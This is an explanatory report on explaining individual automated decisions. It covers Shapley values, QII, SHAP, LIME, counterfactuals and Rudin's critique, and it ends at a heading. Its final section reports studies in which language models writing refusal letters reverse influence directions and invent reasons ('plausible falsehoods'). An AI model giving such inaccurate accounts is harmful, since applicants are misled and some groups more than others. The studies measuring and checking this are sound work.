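Datta and colleagues used Shapley values to write reports for individuals with surprising results. One, whom they call Mr X, is a 23-year-old in the adult data. He has capital gains of $14,344, yet a forest of decision trees classed him as having a low income. Only 2.1% of people in the data with capital gains above $10,000 have low incomes. Mr X is of Asian or Pacific Islander origin and his country is recorded as Vietnam, so he might suspect that his ethnicity or country was the reason for this result.

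His report instead lists marital status, relationship and education as the main influences. He has never married, he is listed as a child in his household, and his education stopped at the eleventh grade. These inputs have negative scores because they lower the quantity of interest, which is his chance of being classed as having a high income. Readers need to know which outcome the analyst chose, because the old woman's positive score for income meant that her income supported her refusal.

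The inputs' influence was different for Mr Y, whom the same forest classified as low-income. He worked in fishing and had capital gains of $41,310 but only a preschool education. His occupation contributed most to the result, and his education contributed little. A global ranking would not have shown which inputs mattered most for either man.

A third report did show that race mattered. Mr Z, a Black man in the arrests data, had no history of smoking or drug use, but the model still predicted a history of arrests. Race, year of birth and gender influenced this prediction most. Datta and colleagues conclude that the model was using his race itself, not just something correlated with it.

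These reports help to identify a reason for a decision, but they don't justify it. Mr X learns that the model used his marital status, but not why a lender should care about it. His scores also depend partly on the model's output for people who couldn't exist, such as a husband who has never married.

### SHAP

In 2017, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee gave the name SHAP to a method of explaining single predictions with Shapley values. SHAP became far better known than QII, with more than 34,000 citations by May 2025, according to a count quoted in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026). One variant of SHAP gives exactly the same scores as QII for an individual.

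SHAP starts from the average prediction and brings in the person's actual values one at a time. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) defines the variant in question with this formula, in slightly different notation:

v(K) = E[f(xₖ, X_rest)]

K is the set of inputs that keep the person's values, xₖ stands for those values, and f is the model. X_rest is the remaining inputs, whose values the analyst draws from the population without regard to the values in K. E is the average over these draws.

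QII goes the other way. It starts with the person's actual inputs and replaces them one at a time. Suppose there are three inputs, and QII replaces income first, then debts, then postcode. The first step compares the real application with one in which only the income is random. SHAP makes the same comparison in its last step if it brings in postcode, then debts, then income. Every step in one method has a matching step in the other, with the order reversed. Since both methods average over all orders, their scores are equal, provided they use the same population and the same output. In symbols:

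ι(S ∪ {i}) − ι(S) = v(K ∪ {i}) − v(K)

Here K contains every input except i and those in S.

We can use the old woman's refusal as a check. The chance of refusal in the whole population is 3/4. If SHAP adds her age first, the chance falls to 1/2, and adding her income then raises it to 1. If SHAP adds her income first, the chance rises from 3/4 to 1, and adding her age then changes nothing. Averaged over the two orders, income contributes (1/2 + 1/4)/2 = 3/8 and age contributes (−1/4 + 0)/2 = −1/8, as before.

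### The dispute over correlated inputs

Another variant of SHAP uses conditional draws, which take the missing inputs only from people who share the values already included. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), the two kinds of draw agree only when the inputs are independent.

Suppose the moving company hires everyone who can lift its heaviest box. Half of its applicants are men and half are women. In this group, 80% of the men and 20% of the women can lift the box. The company rejects a woman who can't lift it.

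Her chance of being hired starts at 0.5, the average for everyone. With independent draws, bringing in her gender leaves it at 0.5, because her lifting ability still comes from a random applicant of either sex. Bringing in her lifting ability reduces it to zero. With conditional draws, bringing in her gender first reduces the chance to 0.2, since her lifting ability now comes from another woman, and bringing in her actual ability removes the other 0.2. If her ability comes first, it removes the whole 0.5 and gender removes nothing. The average gives these scores:

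| Type of draw | Gender | Lifting ability |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | −0.5 |
| Conditional | −0.15 | −0.35 |

Janzing and colleagues prefer independent draws because they correctly show that the company's system ignores gender. The advantage is even clearer if a second company hires every man and no women. For the same applicant, independent draws give gender a score of −0.5 and lifting ability a score of 0, while conditional draws give them −0.35 and −0.15. The second company could cite the conditional scores to claim that 30% of her rejection was due to her lifting ability, which it never considered.

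Conditional draws avoid impossible applicants, and the conditional score of −0.15 for gender reflects a real association. If we know only that an applicant is a woman, we should expect the first company to hire her with a probability of 0.2 rather than 0.5, but this doesn't prove that the company used her gender.

Conditional scores are also harder to interpret, because each depends on relationships in the population as well as on the model. *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) explains that fixing one input changes the expected values of the others, which in turn affects the scores. Conditional scores are also harder to calculate. Mr X has thirteen inputs, so there are 8,190 sets of them to condition on, excluding the empty set and the full one. Few people, if any, will share all of his values in most of the larger sets, so the analyst has to estimate what such people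 would be like, and errors in those estimates become errors in his explanation. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) proposes a way to put confidence intervals on conditional scores of overall importance, and notes that two existing software packages offer none with established guarantees.

A reader of SHAP scores may not be able to tell which kind of draw produced them. The same paper notes that recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used program for tree-based models, use independent draws by default. Sarpong and Commey argue that every method of this type makes assumptions, and that asking which of two methods is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. They sensibly want authors to report the assumptions along with the scores. But a legal question can determine which axioms to prefer. If the law forbids a company to use gender,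 the relevant scores are the ones that give gender a zero when the company doesn't use it.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) criticize both kinds of draw in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*. Independent draws ignore any effect that one input has through another, such as gender's effect through lifting ability. Conditional draws can reverse cause and effect. At the moving company, 80% of those who can't lift the box are women, so learning that someone can't lift it makes it more likely that the person is a woman, even though lifting ability doesn't affect gender.

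Several methods handle this with a diagram of causes and effects, as *CAFÉ* does. Asymmetric Shapley values average only over orders in which causes come before their effects. If gender affects lifting ability, the analyst adds gender first, and the rejected woman's scores become −0.3 for gender and −0.2 for lifting ability. Sun and colleagues object that a cause never gets credit for what it adds after its effects have been added. Their method divides the influence among the links in the diagram instead of among the inputs, so gender's direct effect on a decision is separate from its effect through lifting ability.

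If the company and the applicant disagree about the diagram, they may also disagree about her scores. Kumar and colleagues warned in 2020 that fixing the mathematical problems with Shapley values would introduce such complications, including a need for causal reasoning. The applicant's score for gender has now been 0, −0.15 and −0.3, although neither she nor the company's system has changed.

A different type of draw may not fix an unstable ranking either. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) studies inputs so strongly correlated that equally good models can rank them in opposite orders. It tested two modes of SHAP on a pair of inputs whose true effects differed by 0.10, and their order flipped at rates of 0.48 and 0.34. Both modes became stable only when the difference was larger. The test used a software package that only approximates conditional draws, so it is weaker evidence about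 the conditional method. Still, a lender that retrains its model should check whether an applicant's main reason stays the same before putting it in a letter.

### Whether the scores mislead

Kumar and colleagues also argued that Shapley values don't suit the purposes for which people want explanations, an objection that applies even when the inputs are independent. For example, the refused loan applicant's scores of eight points and three points don't tell her what to change. Datta and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They say that the Shapley and Banzhaf measures don't reflect which changes are possible or desirable, and suggest that an analyst could leave out sets of inputs that are too large to be realistic. If an applicant can change only one input at a time, the analyst would keep only the redraws of a single input.

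*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) raises a more fundamental objection, showing that a relevant input can have a Shapley value of zero while an irrelevant one has a nonzero value. An input counts as relevant if it belongs to at least one of the smallest sets of inputs that guarantee the decision, whatever values the other inputs take. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) adds that an irrelevant input can have the highest score.

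Létoffé and colleagues give an example with two inputs, each 0 or 1. If the first input is 1, the model returns 1, whatever the second input is. If the first is 0, the model returns 1.5 when the second is 1 and −0.5 when it is 0. All four combinations are equally common, so the average output is 0.75. The task is to explain the model's output when both inputs are 1.

The first input guarantees the output of 1, so it is relevant, and the second is not. But adding the first input before the second raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1, and adding it after the second lowers the expected output from 1.25 to 1. These effects cancel, so its Shapley value is zero. The second input raises the expected output by 0.5 if it is added first and adds nothing if it is added second, so its Shapley value is 0.25. Independent and conditional draws give the same result here because the inputs are unrelated.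 Later examples by the same critics show that the problem also occurs in models whose outputs change smoothly.

The arithmetic is right, but anyone who reads a score of zero as "this input made no difference" will be wrong about this model. The scores correctly describe how the output differs from the average, which is what SHAP is designed to divide among the inputs. Whether they mislead therefore depends partly on how the reader interprets them.

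The Shapley value is easier to defend in another of Huang and Marques-Silva's examples, which has three yes-or-no inputs and can be thought of as a loan decision. If an applicant has a guarantor, the lender looks only at the guarantor's record; otherwise, it looks only at her own. Suppose her record is good but her guarantor's is bad, so the lender refuses her. Having a guarantor with a bad record is enough to ensure refusal, so her own record is irrelevant under the definition. If all combinations of inputs are equally common, the Shapley values for approval are −3/8 for the guarantor's record, −1/4 for having a guarantor and +1/8 for her own record.

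The score of +1/8 might lead her to think that the lender looked at her record this time, which it did not. But her record would get her the loan if she applied again without the guarantor, and an explanation that called her record irrelevant would leave this out. Telling her to apply alone would be more useful than either set of numbers.

The critics propose keeping the Shapley formula but changing what it divides. In their version, a set of inputs is worth 1 if it guarantees the decision and 0 if it doesn't. In the two-input example, the first input scores 1 and the second 0. For the applicant with the guarantor, having a guarantor and the guarantor's bad record score 1/2 each, and her own record scores 0. Irrelevant inputs always score 0 under this definition.

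Létoffé and colleagues compared these corrected scores with ordinary SHAP on eleven combinations of model and dataset. On a scale from 0 to 1, the two rankings' average agreement on the top five inputs ranged from 0 for a neural network that read handwritten digits to 0.84 for a decision tree that classified irises. They conclude that the methods are essentially uncorrelated, which is too strong for the irises but fair for several of the larger datasets. *The Explanation Game* (2025) likewise reports that SHAP's rankings were misleading in almost all of its tests.

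These experiments show that the choice between the two definitions often changes the ranking a person would receive, so it can't be left to a software default. They don't show that the corrected scores are better, because the critics call a score misleading when it doesn't match their own idea of relevance.

The corrected scores also omit information that an applicant might want. In the points-based loan system, her income, debts and missed payment together guarantee the refusal, but no two of them guarantee it if the third can vary freely, so each scores 1/3 and the postcode scores 0. The scores would be the same if the missed payment had deducted four points instead of six, even though she would then have been only one point short of approval.

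## Fitting a simpler model or finding a reversing change

An influence score measures how much an input mattered to the refused applicant's decision, but she can't use it to work out what the lender would have decided about a different application. Two other kinds of explainer address that question. A surrogate model is a simpler model fitted to the decision system's outputs, either for all applicants or only for those similar to one applicant, and read in place of the system. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have reversed the decision.

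### Imitating the system

Researchers began fitting surrogates to neural networks in the early 1990s and called this rule extraction. According to *Rule Extraction Algorithm for Deep Neural Networks* (2016), the goal was a description that people could understand and that came close to the network's predictions. Some methods translate the network neuron by neuron. *Demystifying Deep Neural Networks Through Interpretation* (2020) notes that one of these, Knowledgetron, is no use for deep networks because its running time grows exponentially with the size of the network. Other methods need only black-box access. One of them, TREPAN, fits a decision tree to the network's outputs, and *X-TREPAN* (2015) builds on it. An extracted rule can be as short as "refuse anyone who meets two of these three conditions: income under $41,000, debts over $7,000, a missed payment". For a deep network, however,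 the rules can become too complicated to be much help to a reader.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, avoid this problem by imitating the system only near the case being explained. Their method, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), creates variants of the case, runs the system on them and fits a short formula to the outputs, giving more weight to variants closer to the original.

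The applicant the points-based lender refused had $10,000 of debt and one missed payment. Suppose the explainer considers only two changes, cutting her debt to $7,000 and removing the missed payment. It scores each version of the application 1 if the lender approves it and 0 if the lender refuses it, and halves the version's weight for each change made. It then picks the formula with the smallest weighted squared error among those that add a fixed amount for each change.

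| Application | System's answer | Weight | Formula fitted with weights | Formula fitted without weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As submitted | 0 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Debts $7,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| No missed payment | 1 | 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Both changes | 1 | 0.25 | 1.44 | 1.25 |

The weighted formula starts at 0.11 and adds 0.67 for each change. It fits the real application and its near neighbours better than the unweighted formula does, but fits the more distant variant worse. The explanation is the two equal amounts, which is fair because either change alone would get her the loan. But a formula that only adds can't account for the second change being unnecessary after the first, so it predicts an impossible 1.44 when she makes both.

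In general, LIME minimizes

Σ π(z) [f(z) − g(z)]², where π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

Here x is the case, z is a variant of it, f is the system, g is the surrogate and D is the distance between x and z. The width σ determines how quickly the weight falls with distance. LIME makes variants of a text by deleting random words, and variants of an image by greying out patches. Ribeiro and colleagues used thousands of variants for each explanation but limited the explanation to at most ten words or patches, because nobody can take in a formula with hundreds of terms.

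LIME can expose a bad model. One classifier sorted online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism and got 94% of the test posts right. LIME showed that it relied on words unrelated to religion, such as "Posting" and "Host". On web pages about the same two subjects, the classifier was right only 57.3% of the time. In another experiment, 27 graduate students saw predictions from a classifier deliberately trained to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible clue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

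A few revealing explanations were enough for the students to find the fault in the model as a whole, but a refused applicant needs the explanation of her own case to be right. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge two reasons it might be wrong. The explainer may be unable to represent what the model responds to. For example, if a model labels sepia photographs "retro", an explainer that can only grey out patches cannot show that the sepia tone mattered. The model may also behave so irregularly, even on inputs close to the case, that no short additive formula fits it. They suggest measuring how well the formula fits the model's outputs on the sampled variants and reporting the result with the explanation.

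### How near is near?

A good fit still depends on which variants count as near. Suppose a lender approves applicants with credit scores of 60 or more and, under a scheme for new borrowers, those with scores from 30 to 40. An applicant with a score of 38 gets a loan. The explainer fits a straight line to the lender's decisions, giving equal weight to every score within a chosen range.

| Scores used | Slope of the line per point | What the line suggests |
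|---|---|---|
| 37 to 39 | 0 | Her score makes no difference |
| 34 to 42 | −0.14 | A higher score would hurt her |
| 0 to 76 | +0.012 | A higher score would help her |

The lender approves everyone within a point of her score, so the line is flat there. From 34 to 42, the only refusals are above 40, so the line slopes down. From 0 to 76, the many approvals above 60 outweigh the few between 30 and 40, so the line slopes up. The slope changes sign when the range extends about 23 points to either side of her score.

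Each line is the best fit for its range, so the fitting procedure gives the explainer no basis for choosing which one to report. The downward slope would be useful to someone whose score may rise by three points before she signs, and the upward slope to someone planning to build up her credit over ten years. In LIME, σ corresponds to the range. Chance also has some effect, because LIME samples its variants at random. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) lists this sampling among the sources of uncertainty that LIME users should not overlook.

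Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, found the same reversal on an invented curve with one input. They imagined someone who wanted to lower her score to −10. The line that fitted most tightly around her case predicted that an input of −2.5 would do it, but the actual score there was 91.5. They searched the curve itself and found that an input of 2.15 would have worked. They compared the problem to telling a driver which way is north. That is enough for a short trip, but on a long one the driver may do better to ignore the compass and find the road between cities.

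Mittelstadt and colleagues describe a three-way trade-off between the surrogate's simplicity, its accuracy and the number of cases it covers. A lender that sends out a surrogate's weights should therefore also state the range the surrogate covers. Otherwise, the applicant with a score of 38 can't tell whether "a higher score would hurt you" applies only to the next three points or to any increase.

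### Searching for a change that works

Wachter and colleagues propose giving people the result of such a search. In their example, an applicant who earns £30,000 learns that the lender would have offered her the loan if she had earned £45,000. Without understanding the model, she can check whether the lender recorded her income correctly, contest the decision if it didn't, or apply again after a pay rise.

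Suppose a lender scores applicants by multiplying income by 0.04 and subtracting 0.06 times debt, both in thousands of dollars, and approves anyone who scores at least 1. An applicant with an income of $40,000 and debts of $15,000 scores 1.6 − 0.9 = 0.7. To gain another 0.3, she could earn $7,500 more (0.3/0.04 = 7.5), owe $5,000 less (0.3/0.06 = 5), or combine the two, for example by earning $3,000 more and owing $3,000 less.

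For models too complex to solve by hand, Wachter and colleagues search for the inputs x′ that minimize

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term measures how far the model's output is from the desired output y′, and d measures how far the new inputs are from the real ones. The search program raises λ step by step until the output is close enough to y′. This is fast for a lender that holds the model, because the search can use the same techniques that trained the model.

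The answer depends on how the lender measures distance, and three reasonable measures give three different answers for the applicant above. The last row assumes that applicants' incomes typically differ from the median income by $15,000, and their debts from the median debt by $4,000.

| What the search keeps small | Closest change |
|---|---|
| Total dollars | $5,000 less debt |
| Sum of the squared dollar amounts | $2,308 more income and $3,462 less debt |
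| Each change divided by the input's typical spread, then added up | $7,500 more income |

Wachter and colleagues prefer the measure in the last row. It treats a change as small if applicants often differ by that much, and it tends to alter few inputs, so the result is easier to put into a sentence. They tested several measures on a model that predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam, looking for changes that would give each student an average prediction. With squared distances, one student would have needed to raise an earlier grade average from 2.7 to an absurd 8.4. With their preferred measure, the same student's grade average stayed at 2.7 and the exam score rose from 18.3 to 34.9.

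The search also changed the race of both black students in the sample to white. Wachter and colleagues take this as evidence that the model's predictions for those students depended on race. Race may also have affected the predictions for the white students, even though the search left their race unchanged, because a counterfactual reveals only some of the inputs a decision depends on.

The closest change may also be one that the person can't make. Nobody can change their race or become ten years younger. An applicant may find it easier to pay off $5,000 than to earn $7,500 more, but the lender doesn't know which is easier for her. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend giving several different counterfactuals and choosing them with the person's capabilities in mind. Giving several also limits a lender's freedom to pick the most convenient reason. If the lender reports only the income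 change, the applicant may never discover that it has recorded a $5,000 debt she has already repaid.

The search treats each input as if it could change alone. Wachter and colleagues defend this for finding mistakes in someone's file, since a clerk can mistype one number without affecting the others. Using the result as advice is riskier, because an applicant who changes careers to earn $7,500 more may also change other inputs that the lender considers, and the lender may have replaced its model by the time she reapplies. A counterfactual describes only the past decision unless the lender promises to honour it, which Wachter and colleagues suggest lenders could do for applicants who meet its terms within a fixed period.

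A counterfactual can also be correct and still be strange advice. The lender that approves scores from 30 to 40 and from 60 up refuses someone who scores 45, and the smallest change that would reverse this is to lower her score by five points. She probably shouldn't try to lower it, but the counterfactual shows her something odd about the lender's rules that she could use to contest the decision.

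### Rudin's argument

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, thinks that organizations should not rely on second models to explain high-stakes decisions. If an explainer matched the system on every input, she argues, it would equal the system, and the lender could use the explainer instead. A simpler explainer must therefore be wrong on some inputs. If it agrees with the system 90% of the time, the person who receives an explanation can't tell whether it is one of the wrong ones, so they can't trust it, and it gives them no reason to trust the system. Rudin concludes that high-stakes decisions call for models that people can read directly, and she disputes the common belief that such models are less accurate.

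Her starting point is correct for a surrogate meant to cover everybody. But a surrogate restricted to a stated group of cases can be simpler than the system and still exactly right for that group. For example, the rule that deducts $6,000 for every missed payment is always right for the points-based lender's applicants with debts above $5,000. In practice, though, a model with thousands of interacting terms may have no group of cases that is both large enough to be useful and simple enough to describe.

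An analyst computes influence measures such as Quantitative Input Influence (QII) by querying the lender's own system, not an imitation of it, so the argument from imitation doesn't apply to them. Apart from sampling error, the result is a fact about that system and the chosen population. A counterfactual is even easier to verify, because a single query can confirm it.

Rudin would probably answer that these are not explanations. She thinks many methods produce "summaries of predictions" and would prefer to call them that. The numbers would be just as true under that name, but her warning is fair, because readers often mistake an influence score for an account of how the system reached its decision.

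Rudin's example of COMPAS is a stronger argument against surrogates. COMPAS is a proprietary system that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that the model depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of depending on race in the same way. Rudin points out that age and criminal history are correlated with race and that COMPAS does not seem to be linear. A linear model might therefore need race to reproduce scores that COMPAS computes without it. A surrogate can closely match a system's outputs and still rely on an input that the system never uses. Redrawing race independently of the other inputs would avoid this mistake, but it requires being able to query COMPAS.

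An applicant can't tell whether a surrogate's explanation of her decision is wrong, but the lender can look for errors by running the surrogate and the system on every applicant. If the surrogate gives a different decision from the system for 100 of 1,000 applicants, the lender can withhold those 100 explanations. Those applicants will still need an explanation from another source.

The lender has to compare the decisions on altered forms as well as the original ones, testing both the changes that the explanation implies and the changes it leaves out. The income rule at the beginning of this report was right about the applicant's form but wrong about some variants of it. The lender must also alter inputs one at a time, because a surrogate that relies on race may match the model's decisions on real people's records very well even if the model does not use race.

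These checks answer much of Rudin's objection when the explanation is a definite claim about what the system would do. But the applicant still depends on the lender's honesty. Wachter and colleagues suggest letting individuals or independent auditors submit queries themselves, which would require the lender to keep a copy of the model it used for the decision. Weld and Bansal also want people to be able to question an explainer until they are satisfied. Neither proposal would help much if the explainer's answers came from the surrogate instead of the system.

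Rudin's conclusion also assumes that an explanation containing errors is not good enough for high-stakes decisions. Several philosophers disagree. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, observes that scientists deliberately distort their theories and models, and that science has never demanded strict fidelity to the truth. She tries to distinguish such idealizations from deceptive explanations. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) similarly defends explanations of single decisions, on the grounds that they may reveal patterns that a description of the whole model would miss, but recommends that researchers set bounds on them and test them.

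Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, cite a study by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists used an AI system to find lung lesions. Their accuracy was 4.7 percentage points higher when the system highlighted the relevant parts of the X-ray than when it didn't. With the highlighting, they were more likely to follow the system when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. Hatherley and colleagues concede that other studies found that explanations had no benefit or made joint human-AI decisions worse.

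The radiologists could look at the X-ray themselves. Mittelstadt and colleagues make a similar point about physics, where Newton's laws are good enough for most engineering but fail at very large and very small scales. Engineers can rely on these laws because they know where the laws fail. A loan applicant can't independently check her creditworthiness as the lender measures it, and has no experience of where the lender's surrogate fails. The case for defending a surrogate as an idealization is therefore much stronger for professionals who use a system every day than for the people it judges.

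An approximate explanation should also provide information about the model beyond its prediction. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) finds this expectation throughout the research, though authors rarely state it. An applicant who already knows that the lender refused her learns nothing from a surrogate that is accurate only for the exact form she submitted.

*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) argues that a scientist can know that a model predicts well and what it relies on without knowing whether the world works the same way. Even a perfect explanation would have this limit, as do Rudin's readable models.

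### A surrogate joined to QII

The division between methods that imitate and methods that measure is less clear in *Latent Factor Interpretations for Collaborative Filtering* (Datta, Kovaleva and colleagues, 2017), which tries to explain a film recommender. The recommender learns only from past ratings. It describes each film by a list of numbers, called latent factors, and each user by a matching list of preferences. To predict a rating, it multiplies each factor by the user's preference for it and adds up the results. An analyst could redraw one of the factors and measure its influence, but the factors have no names, so telling a user "you will like this film because of factor 17" would not explain the prediction.

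They therefore trained simple models to predict each film's factors from facts such as its genre, director and keywords. They replaced the real factors in the recommender with the predicted ones, left the user's preferences unchanged, and called the result a shadow model. They then used QII to measure how much each fact about the film influenced the shadow model's rating.

Suppose a user's preferences are 3 and 1, and a science-fiction film has factors of 1.2 and 0.5. The recommender predicts a rating of 3 × 1.2 + 1 × 0.5 = 4.1 stars. If the shadow model estimates the factors as 1.3 and 0.2, it also predicts 3.9 + 0.2 = 4.1 stars, although both of its factors are wrong. Datta, Kovaleva and colleagues guard against this by measuring the error in both the factors and the ratings. Decision trees did better than linear models on both measures. One tree was the best on both, but among the remaining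 models, the one that predicted ratings most accurately did not estimate the factors most accurately.

Suppose the shadow model would estimate the first factor as 0.8 if the film were not science fiction, which would lower its rating to 2.6. If half of all films are science fiction, redrawing the genre gives an average of 3.35, so the genre has an influence of 0.75 stars. This measurement is exact for the shadow model, but the genre has no influence in the real recommender, which never receives it.

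Rudin's argument fully applies here. "We recommend this film because it is science fiction" has the same form as "this person is predicted to be arrested because of his race", when the system uses only data correlated with genre or race. An analyst can compare the two predicted ratings for any film, but she can't test the explanation by changing the genre in the real recommender, because genre isn't one of its inputs. She could try a film of another genre, but it would differ in many other ways too.

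The shadow model is easier to defend than ProPublica's surrogate because it keeps part of the original system. If it gets the factors right, the user's preferences act on them exactly as they do in the recommender. Datta, Kovaleva and colleagues also tested it on simulated users whose preferences they had chosen. With three preferences per user, its explanations scored 0.75 out of 1 for matching the true preferences, compared with 0.51 for partly randomized preferences and 0 for random ones. With ten preferences, the scores were 0.22, 0.19 and 0, and the difference between the first two could have been due to chance. Some of the errors may have come from the recommender, because the method recovered the simulated preferences perfectly when the researchers built a recommender by hand to encode them.

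For films, this may be good enough, since a viewer who gets a poor explanation loses very little. A lender could face the same problem if its model turned an applicant's bank transactions into unnamed factors. The lender might tell her that it refused her for gambling, because a shadow model linked gambling to the factors that lowered her score. She could stop gambling and find that her score had not changed. To support its claim, the lender would have to change the transactions, which the real system receives as input, and show that the system's decision changed with them.

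## Producing reasons in words

A second algorithm can use one of three methods to write a letter telling an applicant why they were refused. It can learn from the reasons people gave for similar decisions, turn measured influence scores into sentences, or read the decision system's internal states and describe what they contain. Each method gives the algorithm different information, and it cannot faithfully report information it was not given.

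Take the applicant whom the points-based lender refused, with Shapley values of −8 points for her debts and −3 for her missed payment.

| Writer | What reaches it | What it can't learn about her refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on loan officers' letters | Her form and the refusal | Whether the system weighs the form as the officers did |
| Given influence scores | Debts −8, missed payment −3 | That the missed payment counts only when debts exceed $5,000 |
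| Given internal states | Numbers from partway through the computation | What the rest of the computation does with them |

A fluent writer can fill any of these gaps with a guess, and nothing in the letter will mark it as one.

### Learning from people's reasons

Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017), in *Rationalization*, built an early system of this kind for the video game Frogger, in which a frog has to cross a busy road and a river. They asked people to think aloud while playing, and matched each remark to the position on the screen and the player's move. They then trained a neural network, similar to those that translate between languages, to turn a position and a move into a remark. A separate program had learned to play the game. When that program jumped left, the network wrote what a person might have said when making that move in the same position.

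People found these remarks more satisfying than other kinds of explanation. But the network received only the position and the move, not the values the playing program had calculated for the alternatives, so its remarks couldn't show why the program chose that move. Ehsan and colleagues acknowledged this, and called the method rationalization because it explains a machine's behaviour as if a human had performed it.

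Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016), in *Generating Visual Explanations*, did something similar for a classifier of bird photographs. They trained a text generator on people's descriptions of birds and gave it a numerical summary of the photo along with the predicted species. Training also rewarded sentences that distinguished the species from others. This encouraged the generator to mention a red eye whenever the classifier predicted a red-eyed species. Members of the same group later warned that such generators may name features that are typical of a species but missing from the photo.

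A lender could train a text-generating model on the letters its loan officers sent before the lender automated their decisions. If the officers often cited missed payments when refusing a loan, the model's explanations would too, even for applicants with debts below $5,000, whose missed payments don't affect the new system's decisions.

### Putting influence scores into sentences

Large language models can write such letters without special training. Developers often give a model the scores from SHAP and ask it to explain them to a layperson. *EvalxNLP* (2025) describes a toolkit for comparing explanation methods. The toolkit uses a language model only to explain scores and never asks it for its own explanation of a decision, because that explanation might be unfaithful.

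Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, measured how often the letters contradict the scores. They took 100 unfavourable decisions from each of four datasets, including one of German loan applications, and had five language models explain each decision. The prompt contained the person's details, typical values among people the system accepted, the predicted risk, the threshold for an unfavourable decision, and the three inputs with the largest SHAP scores. Another language model then extracted each input's stated value, direction and rank from each letter, to be compared with the prompt. The researchers checked 100 of these extractions by hand and found 94 entirely correct.

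| Language model | Values correct | Ranks correct | Directions correct | Directions correct, loans only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| claude-sonnet-4-6 | 98.9% | 92.4% | 98.6% | 98.0% |
| gpt-4.1 | 99.8% | 90.6% | 94.4% | 92.7% |
| mistral-large-2512 | 95.0% | 80.5% | 89.7% | 81.0% |
| ministral-14b | 92.9% | 72.8% | 76.2% | 67.8% |
| gpt-4o-mini | 95.5% | 72.5% | 71.2% | 60.5% |

A letter usually covers three inputs. If the errors were independent, about one letter in 24 would contain at least one reversed direction at an accuracy of 98.6%, compared with nearly two in three at 71.2%.

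In 86% of these reversals, the letter gave something that had helped the person as a reason for the refusal. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such statements plausible falsehoods. In the loan data, a "critical" credit history or the lack of a checking account sometimes counted in an applicant's favour, but gpt-4o-mini never described this correctly. An applicant who believed its letter might open a checking account and weaken her next application.

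Models also invented reasons when the prompt seemed to contain none for the decision. In a third of the cases about students, all three inputs favoured the student, but the system assigned remedial classes anyway. It did so whenever the predicted risk of failing reached 10%, which probably explains many of these cases. The prompt stated that threshold, but instead of citing it, the two Mistral models described strengths as weaknesses, telling students who had never failed a class that they had "faced challenges in the past".

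Such errors can affect one group more than another. In data on Saudi employees, having one to five years of work experience made a favourable decision more likely, but gpt-4o-mini reversed this in 37 of 39 letters. More women than men had this amount of experience. As a result, 70% of men but only 37% of women received letters that gave the right direction for the most important input. Hiding the employees' sex from the language model would not solve this, because the error depends on their experience.

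Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, tried to prevent invented reasons by restricting the prompt. They gave a small language model the four strongest influences on a loan decision and told it to avoid jargon and numbers. In the case they audited, the model reversed the direction of three of the four. One case from a model with 2.7 billion parameters is little evidence of how often larger models fail, but their recommendation that the lender check the finished letter rather than rely on the instructions applies to larger models too.

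He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, tested such a check. To leave room for improvement, they chose the worst of four batches, in which 31 of 100 letters contained errors. A language model extracted each letter's claims, ordinary code compared them with the SHAP table, and the writing model revised the letter using a list of the mismatches. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as both writer and extractor, the check initially flagged 30 of the 31 faulty letters. It flagged 6 letters after one revision and 3 after two. The same extractor guided the revisions and scored the results, so any errors it missed would count as successes. He and Martens examined the letters it still rejected, but considered it impractical to check all those it accepted.

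They also tried adding a second critic to improve the writing. Its suggestions sometimes reversed an influence to fit common sense. Two designs used this critic, and at the end 28 letters in one and 25 in the other still had errors. A lender that asks for smoother letters may therefore get less faithful ones.

Neither study's accuracy figures cover the explanations that language models add to the scores. One of He and Martens's letters, about a football match, gave the correct direction for every input. But it also attributed a team's 22 fouls to a lack of discipline that may have disrupted its rhythm, and the SHAP table contained nothing about either. Similarly, a letter might correctly tell the applicant that her debts counted against her and then add that people with such debts tend to manage money badly. The lender would have to delete that clause or find evidence for it.

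A letter can also match the scores exactly and still mislead. "Your missed payment lowered your total by three points" agrees with the applicant's Shapley value, but a clean record would have raised her total by six points, enough for her to get the loan. Comparing the letter with the scores would not reveal this, so the lender would have to tell the writer which changes would have reversed the decision.

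### Measuring outside the language model

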